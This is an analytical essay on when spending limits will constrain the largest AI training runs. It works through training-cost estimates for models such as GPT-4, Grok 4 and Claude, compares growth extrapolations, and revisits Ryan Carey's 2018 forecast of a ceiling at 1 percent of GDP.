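# Spending limits on the largest AI training runs, measured against company revenue and GDP

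## What a spending ceiling is and how to calculate when it binds

Modern AI models acquire their abilities through training, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on many examples. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting those parameters, and the final training run produces the model a company releases. The size of a run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, which developers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute has fairly reliably produced better models, so AI companies have kept making their largest runs larger. Korinek (2024) reported in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that the compute in the largest runs had doubled about every six months over the preceding decade, or roughly quadrupled each year.

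Most of that growth came from higher spending. Chips improve by much less than fourfold a year, so developers bought or rented more of them. A cost that nearly triples every year will eventually exceed any company's revenue and then any country's GDP, so spending can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely. A spending ceiling is the most that a given payer could or would spend on one training run. The ceiling binds when the cost of the largest run reaches it. How long spending can keep driving up compute therefore depends on how high the ceiling is and how fast it rises.

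### Where the compute comes from

A large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), working on the same model for weeks or months in a data centre with enough power to run them. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Electricity is a small part of the cost. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts energy at 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing four well-known models.

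A developer who wants more compute can spend more, get more computation out of each dollar, or let the chips run for longer. The amount of computation that a dollar buys is called price-performance, and it gives a simple identity:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Korinek works out how fast spending must have grown from the growth in compute and chip efficiency. Compute that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years. Chip efficiency doubles in that time, so spending must grow 8-fold, or about 2.8-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues estimated costs directly and found somewhat slower growth of 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates gives compute growth of about 3.2-fold a year, less than the 4-fold implied by a six-month doubling.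 Changes in number formats probably explain some of the gap. Cottier and colleagues base their depreciation rate on price-performance at 32-bit precision, and they note that accounting for the switch to shorter, less precise numbers would make the improvement faster.

The identity has no term for the length of a run, and whether it needs one depends on how costs are counted. A developer who rents chips pays by the hour, so a run twice as long costs twice as much, and the spending term already covers the extra compute. For a developer who already owns the chips, another month costs little beyond electricity and the lost use of the chips for other work, so the length of the run becomes a third factor in the multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018.

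Growth from longer training runs is close to running out, because a long run locks in old technology. If a model has to be ready on a fixed date, starting a year earlier gives the chips another year to work but ties the run to hardware and training methods that are a year older. By Epoch AI's figures, training methods improve 3-fold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold, or about 4.05-fold together. A run of T years then achieves an amount proportional to T ÷ 4.05^T, which is greatest at T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate of 8.6 months for the longest sensible run. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length in about May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

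### The price of 10^26 operations

It is worth working out one cost from scratch. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on the H100, an Nvidia chip that has been a standard for training since 2023, and assume that each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second. (This is an assumption. It corresponds to roughly 40 percent of the chip's rated peak in 16-bit arithmetic, with the rest lost to waiting for data and for other chips.)

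10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour and a useful speed of 4×10^14 FLOP per second per chip, a dollar buys about 7×10^17 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore costs about $140 million, and 32,000 chips could finish it in 90 days. Cost is proportional to compute, so 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.4 billion at the same price. If the useful speed were 3×10^14 instead, each run would cost a third more.

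The $2 price was low by the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 per H100-hour for 28 November, which brings the cost of the run to about $205 million. The estimate also depends on whether one uses completed rentals or advertised rates. In mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Those prices would put the run at $190 million and $245 million, respectively.

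A large lab probably pays less than the advertised rate because it signs long contracts. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year H100 contracts at $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. At those prices, a customer who signed in autumn 2025 could have done the run for less than $140 million, while one who signed in spring 2026 would have paid up to about $190 million.

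Newer chips may not make a training run cheaper. Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour on 28 November, and at that price it would have to do more than three times as much useful work per hour as an H100 to be the cheaper option. SemiAnalysis noted in April that H100s could still offer the best performance per dollar for training.

Rent is only one way to price a run. Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised cost, which is the part of the hardware's price charged to one run, according to how long the run occupies the hardware. In their model a chip loses value as better chips appear, and after a year it is worth about 72 percent of what it cost. For a run that is short compared with a year, this comes to:

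amortised cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

A 90-day run therefore uses up about 8 percent of the value of its hardware. The upfront cost is far larger because it covers the full price of the chips and data centre, which must exist before a run can start. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had an amortised cost of $40 million, including energy, on hardware that cost $800 million to acquire. If each H100 costs $40,000 with its share of the servers and network, the 32,000 chips for the run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $1.3 billion upfront, of which the run uses up about $100 million.

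Rental prices tend to be higher than the amortised figure. Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, costs at public cloud rates averaged about twice the amortised costs. The researchers expect those rates to overstate what developers pay, because most developers own their hardware or have private agreements. All of these prices cover a single run, but a developer's budget must also cover staff, experiments and inference (running the trained model to answer users).

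### Three limits that get called a ceiling

People who say that AI training will hit a spending limit can mean quite different things.

A spending ceiling may mean the most that a payer can raise, which can be much more than it has in the bank. This depends on its revenue and cash, and on what investors and lenders will put up. Borrowing by other companies can give an AI lab a cluster whose upfront cost it could not have paid. SemiAnalysis describes labs signing four- and five-year contracts for clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts. The companies that own the chips then borrow against those contracts to build the clusters. Often a large cloud company signs the contract itself and resells the compute to the lab, so the lender relies on the cloud company's credit.

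Or they may mean willingness to pay, which is the amount a payer would choose to spend given the expected return. Suppose a lab could raise $10 billion, and a $1 billion run would bring in $3 billion while a $3 billion run would bring in $4 billion. Both runs make a profit, but the larger one costs $2 billion more and brings in only $1 billion more. Of the two, a sensible lab would choose the smaller, even though it could raise enough for either. The opposite case is also common, where a lab is convinced that a huge run would pay for itself but can't persuade anyone with the money to fund it.

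The remaining possible limit is what the economy can supply. Only a limited number of chips, data centres and power connections are available in a given year, and for a while in 2026 buyers ran into this limit. SemiAnalysis reported in April that on-demand capacity had sold out across all types of GPU, and that customers had already booked everything due to come online until August or September.

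A chip shortage also reduces how much computing a given budget buys. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year contract price of an H100 rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, so the same budget rented 28 percent fewer chip-hours. The 1.35-fold yearly improvement in price-performance is a long-run average, and a shortage can outweigh it for a year or so.

The shortage may have eased since. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in late November 2026. The EconoTimes figures for the same period are mixed. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 5.7 percent in a week, while the H100's rose 2.1 percent.

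There are also two ways to forecast the largest run. A bottom-up estimate starts from one payer and works out a ceiling from its revenue, budget, borrowing power or, for a government, GDP. A top-down extrapolation continues the past growth of total spending or compute without asking who pays. For example, Korinek's paper says there may be trillion-dollar training runs by the end of the decade if current trends continue. That is somewhat generous even as an extrapolation. Korinek put the cost of the largest models at the time at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if a run cost $1 billion in late 2024, the cost would have to triple every year for 6.3 years to reach $1 trillion, at the start of 2031. The bigger problem is that the extrapolation leaves out whether anyone would have a trillion dollars and want to spend it on one model. Checking that requires a bottom-up estimate.

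### How long until the ceiling binds

The two kinds of forecast fit together. The extrapolation shows where cost is heading, the bottom-up estimate gives the ceiling, and the ceiling binds where they meet. If both cost and ceiling grow at steady rates, the time until then is:

t = ln(ceiling ÷ current cost) ÷ (ln of yearly cost growth − ln of yearly ceiling growth)

The top of the fraction measures how far away the ceiling is, and the bottom measures how fast the gap closes.

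Suppose the largest run costs $0.5 billion, the cost grows 2.4-fold a year, and the ceiling is $50 billion, or 100 times the current cost. Since ln 100 is 4.6 and ln 2.4 is 0.88, the cost reaches a fixed ceiling in 4.6 ÷ 0.88 years, or a little over 5. If the ceiling grows 1.5-fold a year, perhaps because the payer's revenue does, the wait nearly doubles to about 10 years. If the ceiling grows 3-fold a year, faster than the cost, it doesn't bind as long as that continues.

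The table repeats the calculation for cost growth of 2.0-fold and 2.9-fold, the ends of Cottier and colleagues' 90 percent interval.

| Yearly growth in cost | Fixed ceiling | Ceiling grows 1.5-fold a year | Ceiling grows 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0-fold | 6.6 years | 16 years | never |
| 2.4-fold | 5.3 years | 9.8 years | never |
| 2.9-fold | 4.3 years | 7.0 years | never |

The date when a spending ceiling binds depends much more on growth rates than on the ceiling's height. If a fixed ceiling is estimated at $50 billion but should be $500 billion, the estimated date is only 2.6 years too early. If the ceiling is growing and the estimate ignores that growth, the date can be wrong by a decade.

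An answer of "never" needs care, because a $50 billion ceiling that grew 3-fold a year would pass $12 trillion after five years, more than a third of US GDP, and no company's revenue can grow that fast for long. Even the 10-year answer assumes a lot, since cost and ceiling would meet at about $2.7 trillion. The formula is most reliable over a few years, because over longer periods the ceiling's growth has to slow towards that of the economy.

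The calculation also goes wrong if it compares an amortised cost with a limit on upfront spending. If the $0.5 billion is an amortised cost, and the hardware costs 20 times as much, as it did for GPT-4, the upfront cost is already $10 billion. A payer with a fixed limit of $50 billion on hardware spending would then reach it in 1.8 years, rather than the 5.3 years calculated from the amortised cost. But the same cluster can later train other models and serve customers, so few payers would charge its full cost to a single run.

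Once a fixed ceiling binds, the spending term in the identity drops to 1, and compute grows only through improving price-performance, at about 1.35-fold a year. A tenfold increase in compute then takes nearly 8 years, compared with about 2 years when spending grows 2.4-fold a year. If the ceiling keeps rising 1.5-fold a year and spending rises with it, the tenfold increase takes a little over 3 years. A developer limited by upfront cost can also use the same chips for longer. Extending a run from 90 days to nine months gives a one-time tripling of compute.

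## What the largest training runs have cost, and where the trend in cost leads

How soon training runs reach a spending limit depends on how much the largest run costs today and how fast that cost is growing. AI companies rarely publish what a run cost, so nearly every figure is an outside estimate. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that outside estimates for its models had usually been too high.

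### How outsiders price a training run

Cottier and colleagues made the most thorough attempt up to 2024 to estimate these costs. From a database of 796 notable models, they picked 41 that were each among the ten most compute-intensive models when released. For each model they needed the chip-hours, which are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one worked on the run. Some developers publish the type and number of chips and the length of the run. When they don't, outsiders have to rely on press reports or divide an estimate of the compute by the speed of the chip.

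The researchers priced those chip-hours in three ways. For their preferred measure, amortised cost plus energy, they looked up the purchase prices of the chips and servers and added 23 percent for the network. By this measure, Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million, second among announced runs to GPT-4 at $40 million. Gemini Ultra's figure was lower even though Epoch AI estimates that it used 5×10^25 FLOP, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4. The likely reason is that Google trains on its own chips, called TPUs. The researchers had no purchase price for these, so they estimated what the chips cost to make.

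The cloud method multiplies chip-hours by a public rental rate from around the time the model came out. Its estimates are higher than the amortised costs but grow at nearly the same rate, so the choice of method affects the estimated cost of one model much more than the trend.

Full development cost is the hardest to estimate. It covers staff, experiments and failed attempts as well as the final run, and the researchers estimated it for only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, which was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They assumed that development as a whole took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. For GPT-4, that raises the compute cost from $40 million for the final run to between $48 million and $160 million for all of development. For staff, they counted the contributors listed on each model's paper, assumed for most of the models that a typical contributor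 gave a fifth of their working time, and multiplied that time by pay, which had a median of $330,000 a year.

Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost, adding 40 to 96 percent to the cost of hardware and energy. A good part of the staff cost is equity, which is hard to value at a young private company. Without equity, the staff share drops to between 19 and 33 percent.

The paper estimates that costs grew 2.4-fold a year (interval 2.0 to 2.9) across models from 2016 to 2023, and the cloud method gave 2.5-fold. When the researchers left out the models whose TPU costs they had to estimate, growth rose to about 3-fold (2.4 to 3.7). The 2.4-fold rate is an average for a group of leading models, and individual models scatter widely around the trend, which explains only 58 percent of the variation in logarithmic cost. The single most expensive run can therefore cost much more or much less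 than the trend predicts.

### The most expensive run so far

The most expensive training run with a public cost estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million. It got the same median whether it priced the chips at rental rates of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour or added the amortised cost of hardware to the cost of electricity.

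Both methods start from the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that number. If the true number were half as large, both cost estimates would halve. Epoch AI based the estimate on what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up from it. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, about 5×10^26 FLOP, provides a rough check on the chip-hours. To do that much computation in 246 million chip-hours, each H100 would have had to sustain 5.6×10^14 useful operations a second, or about 57 percent of its rated peak in 16-bit arithmetic. That is high compared with the 40 percent assumed for the run of 10^26 FLOP in the previous section. xAI may have done part of the training in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the two estimates may be off by about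 a third. An error of that size wouldn't be surprising, since xAI has published so little about the model.

Epoch AI's September 2026 summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost of a training run, in 2023 dollars, has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

The growth rate depends on the end date. The record cost rose from $40 million to $490 million in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or 2.9-fold a year, which is at the top of the interval from 2024. If no training run had cost more than Grok 4's by September 2026, growth since GPT-4 would be about 2-fold a year, at the bottom of the interval.

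Epoch AI currently publishes two different growth rates for training costs. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, gives 3.5-fold a year, while a separate page still gives 2.4-fold for large-scale models. The samples probably differ, since the dashboard deals mainly with language models since 2020. The 3.5 figure may also have been calculated from other trends rather than freshly measured from costs, because dividing the dashboard's 5-fold annual growth in compute by its 1.49-fold annual growth in chip performance per dollar gives 3.4.

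The higher rate doesn't fit the public estimates. If costs had grown 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, they would have reached $4.4 billion by December 2026, about nine times the estimate for Grok 4. Even the 2.4-fold rate now gives costs above the public estimates. Cottier and colleagues used it in 2024 to predict that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. With a month to go, the highest public estimate is half of that. Either somebody has trained a billion-dollar model without outsiders being able to tell, or the highest training cost has fallen behind the trend.

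There are reasons to think it has fallen behind. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that a run of 10^27 FLOP would tie up a company's chips for months. Most companies would also have to split it between several data centres, which is less efficient. Meanwhile, researchers found cheaper ways to improve their models, including training them to reason at length before they answer. Some people believe xAI has completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer considers this dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 10^26.

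### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Outsiders can seldom check their estimates of training compute against a developer's own records. A partial check became possible on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's training results over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The paper mainly responds to an OpenAI proposal about how labs might pace their progress. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

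*backslashN's Shortform* (BackslashN, 2026) also quotes a remark that the models used "considerably less" than the threshold "in many cases". The post reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A figure for the first stage alone could have left out a large part of the cost.

The final training compute for most of the year's Claude models therefore cost less than $205 million, the price of 10^26 FLOP at late-November rental rates, and for some it cost much less. Anthropic had earlier told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Yet in 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that developers would probably spend close to a billion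 dollars on a single run that year.

Kaplan's statement doesn't affect the record, which belongs to xAI, but it casts doubt on some of the entries below it. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5×10^26 FLOP, and marks the figure as speculative. It reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than earlier Claude models and might match the biggest models of its competitors. Kaplan was writing about the models of 2026, so he didn't correct this number directly. But if most of the models that came after Opus 4 needed less than 10^26 FLOP, Opus 4 probably did too. Epoch AI had also projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, which now looks too high.

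If outsiders estimate 2016 costs correctly but overestimate 2026 costs by a factor of two, the error inflates yearly growth over the decade by the tenth root of 2, or 7 percent. A measured 2.4-fold yearly increase would then really be 2.2-fold, which is well inside the interval. Over three years, the same error would turn a true 1.9-fold yearly increase into a measured 2.4-fold. The long-run trend therefore holds up fairly well under Kaplan's correction, but claims that cost growth has sped up in the last few years deserve much more suspicion.

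The correction may not apply to other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks the company trains more efficiently than its peers, though he can't see their data. If he's right, estimates for OpenAI or Google could be accurate even though those for Anthropic were too high.

"Most" also allows for a few expensive exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes, guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10^26. He considers 3×10^26 for one of them, which would cost about $600 million at late-2026 rental prices and slightly exceed Grok 4. He suggests 1.5×10^27, or about $3 billion, for the larger model that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. These are guesses, and Nesov had just lowered his earlier ones because of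 Kaplan's post.

The disclosure also suggests a weaker link between cost and quality, since a company in 2026 could train some of the best models in the world for less than half what Grok 4 had cost a year earlier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but gains from reinforcement learning raised the score on Anthropic's index of capabilities from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

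Better methods could either raise or lower the amount a lab is willing to spend on a single run. A lab that can make progress with runs of $100 million has less need to risk $1 billion on one. But better methods also get more out of a billion-dollar run, and if customers pay a lot for the very best model, the larger run may become more attractive than before.

### Where the extrapolations lead

Before the 2024 paper, Ben Cottier forecast training costs in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*. His best guess was that the cost of the most expensive run would reach $233 billion in 2040, with a 90 percent interval of 2033 to 2062. That amount was 1 percent of US GDP in 2021, a threshold he took from a 2020 forecast.

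He assumed that the largest run would cost $380 million in 2025 and that the cost would then grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or 1.6-fold. A $233 billion run costs 613 times as much, or 2.79 orders of magnitude more, so the cost would reach that level in 2.79 ÷ 0.2, or about 14 years. That would be around 2039, close to the published date. But a year later, he and his colleagues measured growth of 2.4-fold a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the cost would reach $233 billion in 2.79 ÷ 0.38, or a little over 7 years, around 2032.

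Some evidence supported the slow rate. Across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, cost had grown 3.1-fold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude). Among the large-scale systems since 2015, it had grown only 1.6-fold a year (0.2 orders of magnitude), but the sample was small and the interval ran from 0.1 to 0.4 orders of magnitude, or about 1.3-fold to 2.5-fold. The 2.4-fold rate lies just inside the top of that interval. Cottier also expected growth to slow as the sums got bigger, and he said his adjustments relied partly on intuition.

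The table shows the year the cost reaches $233 billion at different growth rates. The three starting costs are Cottier's central guess for 2025 and the two ends of his 90 percent interval.

| Yearly growth in cost | Starting at $55 million | Starting at $380 million | Starting at $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold (0.1 orders of magnitude) | 2061 | 2053 | 2047 |
| 1.6-fold (0.2) | 2043 | 2039 | 2036 |
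| 2.0-fold (0.3) | 2037 | 2034 | 2032 |
| 2.4-fold (0.38) | 2035 | 2032 | 2031 |
| 3.5-fold (0.54) | 2032 | 2030 | 2029 |

The highest starting cost is 27 times the lowest, but if costs grow 2.4-fold a year, that difference moves the date by only four years. If the starting cost is fixed at $380 million, the difference between the lowest and highest growth rates in the table moves the date by 23 years.

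Cottier's starting cost has held up well, since Grok 4 cost $490 million in 2025. His slow growth rate is more plausible now than it was in 2024. Starting from $380 million at the beginning of 2025, the largest run would cost about $920 million by December 2026 at the slow rate and $2 billion at the fast rate of 2.4-fold a year. The highest known cost is below both. The fast rate fits 2016 to 2023 better, but no public evidence since the middle of 2025 shows that costs have kept growing that fast.

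Other extrapolations have used faster growth. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, calculated that the largest run would cost $140 billion by 2030, though he called the calculation naive. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, extended the trend and found that the cost of a run would exceed US GDP in the mid-2030s. The two results lie on nearly the same trend line. If the cost triples every year from GPT-4's $40 million, it passes $140 billion in the summer of 2030 and $30 trillion in the middle of 2035.

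Heim's crossing is most useful for showing that a yearly tripling of costs would have to slow well before 2035. But a few companies could conceivably find the $140 billion in Sevilla's figure, though not necessarily for a single model.

A 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues produced a similar-looking number using a different method. The study found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer had roughly doubled every year. xAI's Colossus, the largest at the time, had cost about $7 billion, and five more doublings would bring the cost of the leading machine in 2030 to about $200 billion.

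The $200 billion is an upfront cost. By the amortisation formula in the previous section, a 90-day run on a machine at that price would use up about $16 billion of its value, and a nine-month run about $48 billion. This projection also depends mostly on the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues found that the upfront cost of training hardware had grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise from $800 million for GPT-4 to about $600 billion by the middle of 2030, three times the supercomputer study's figure.

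### Chips and power until 2030

All of these extrapolations assume that someone can build the computing capacity the money is meant to buy. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year until 2030, when the largest run would use about 2×10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It estimated the largest run that each of four possible obstacles would allow, assuming that a run could last two to nine months and that one company could get 10 to 40 percent of the available chips and power.

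| Possible obstacle | Estimated supply for 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several regions | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delays inside the computation | (not a supply) | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

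Tokens are the pieces that make up a model's training data, mostly words and parts of words. The delays occur because some steps of training can't start until others finish, no matter how many chips there are.

Epoch AI found power to be the tightest of these constraints, followed by chips. It based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model that took 4×10^25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama used, or roughly 6 gigawatts. That is more than Epoch AI expected a single site to have, but a company could reach it by spreading the run over several regions. Epoch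 AI concluded that runs of this size would very likely be possible by 2030.

Even if such a training run is possible, the study finds that it depends on developers' willingness to invest "hundreds of billions of dollars". It leaves a full analysis of that decision to others. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) likewise call investment a key potential bottleneck in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of their paper. They argue that developers will struggle to raise enough money for the hardware unless investors come to believe that the returns justify the cost.

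The 2×10^29 FLOP run would cost roughly $410 billion at the H100 rental rate of late November 2026. If price-performance improves between 1.35-fold and 1.49-fold a year, the same run would cost roughly $83 billion to $123 billion at the end of 2030. Sevilla's naive estimate of $140 billion is a little above that range.

The largest known runs kept pace for a while with the study's assumption that compute grows 4-fold a year. Starting from GPT-4's 2×10^25 FLOP, that rate gives 5×10^26 in July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. By December 2026 it gives 3.6×10^27, about seven times the largest publicly known run. Compute would now have to grow about 4.3-fold a year from Grok 4's level to reach 2×10^29 by the end of 2030.

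A lack of hardware doesn't explain the gap. *Trends in AI* lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI data centre, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns it. If the whole site worked on one model, it could supply Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours in a week. In 90 days, at the useful speed assumed for the 10^26 run, it could do 4.7×10^27 FLOP, more than nine times what Grok 4 took. That computing would be worth $9.6 billion at November's rental price, and the owner couldn't use the chips for anything else during that time.

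## The 2018 forecast: Ryan Carey's ceiling of 1 percent of GDP

In July 2018, Ryan Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, responded to an OpenAI analysis from that May with *Interpreting AI compute trends*. Carey asked how long anyone could keep paying for AI experiments that grew tenfold every year. The most expensive experiment at the time had cost perhaps $10 million.

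OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the training compute of well-known AI results since 2012. The first was AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two graphics cards in less than a week. The largest was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's lab DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go, using 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Compute had grown roughly tenfold a year, doubling every 3.4 months. (OpenAI first said 3.5 months, the figure Carey used.) AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, quotes OpenAI's calculation that Moore's Law, a doubling of computing power every 18 months, would have produced only 12-fold growth over the same period.

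OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit this eventually, but thought the absolute limits were still far away because the world was spending $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, while the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million.

### How Carey calculated the limit

Carey needed a starting cost, a growth rate and a ceiling. He used the cost of AlphaGo Zero as the starting cost and estimated it in two ways. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that the hardware cost up to $35 million. Other projects shared that hardware, so Carey put AlphaGo Zero's part at $10 million to $30 million. The final run would also have cost $35 million at Google's public rental rates, but Carey guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that. This gave him $3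 million to $10 million for the whole experiment, and he settled on $10 million.

Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold in 0.97 years. Cost grows a little more slowly because chips improve. Carey assumed that the compute a dollar buys would grow tenfold every 12 years, as it had recently, or every 4 years, as it had over the previous quarter-century. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. His assumption about chips has held up well, since Epoch AI's estimates of price-performance growth, 1.35-fold and 1.49-fold a year, amount to a tenfold improvement every 7.7 and 5.8 years.

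Carey assumed that the US government was the richest possible funder and that it could spend at most 1 percent of GDP on one experiment, about the share that went to the Manhattan Project. This gave a ceiling of $200 billion. For private companies he chose $20 billion, because Amazon had spent $22.6 billion on research and development in 2017 and Google $16.6 billion.

The time left is the number of factors of ten between the current cost and the ceiling, multiplied by the years each one takes. Carey also considered specialised chips that would add three more factors of ten by making compute 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the normal improvement.

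| Payer | Ceiling | Factors of ten above $10 million | Years until the ceiling | Years with chips 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | $20 billion | 3.3 | 3.7 to 4.6 | 7.1 to 8.8 |
| US government | $200 billion | 4.3 | 4.9 to 6.0 | 8.2 to 10.2 |

He rounded these to 3.5–4.5 years for a company and 5–6 years for the government, and gave an overall range of 3.5–10 years.

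Carey's formula mistakenly uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases in compute per year, when it is the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold. With this corrected, the cost grows tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and the ceilings arrive three to six months sooner, which hardly matters for a forecast with a range of several years.

Carey described his figures as upper bounds, since the trend could end sooner if, for example, AI research proved less economically useful than expected. His forecast contradicted Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for another five years. By Carey's figures, no company could have kept up for that long, and the government could have managed at most a year more. Even OpenAI's trillion-dollar limit was fairly close, because at Carey's growth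 rates the cost of hardware would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in six to seven and a half years.

### Whether fast growth in compute was good news for AI

Brockman also used the trend to argue that human-level AI might arrive soon. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, thought the opposite conclusion was more natural. Someone who assumed that compute had followed Moore's Law would have credited AI's known progress since 2012 to 12 times as much compute, when it had taken 300,000 times as much. Each increase in compute had therefore achieved less than they thought. If growth this fast couldn't last, as Carey had argued, progress would probably slow soon.

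Garfinkel compared AI with drug development, where companies have spent exponentially more on research and used much better tools, yet have found new drugs at only a steady rate. People in that industry see this as a bad sign. Garfinkel thought anyone who wanted to treat AI differently should give clear reasons.

*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, treats capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute is higher than people thought and capability is the same, the algorithms must be worse. *On AI and Compute* largely accepts this but doubts that anyone could measure capability precisely enough to hold it fixed. The unexpectedly high compute might partly mean that AI systems were already more capable than people had realised. When a commenter pressed the point, the author agreed that Garfinkel would be right if researchers had a good measure of the distance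 to human-level AI and had known roughly how fast they were approaching it.

The reply also compares AI with the human brain. If a brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, it performs roughly 10^25 in 18 years. The author expected an AI project of that size within two years if the trend held, at a cost of about $700 million, and within five years even if growth slowed. GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP four years after the reply, at an estimated cost of $40 million.

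Garfinkel was right that the growth in compute couldn't last, but progress didn't slow down as he thought it probably would. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Compute has grown about half as fast during the 2020s as it did in OpenAI's data, so better methods must have made up for much of the difference.

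### The trend ended before the money ran out

By early 2021, data on newer models showed that the trend in OpenAI's chart had stopped at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years.

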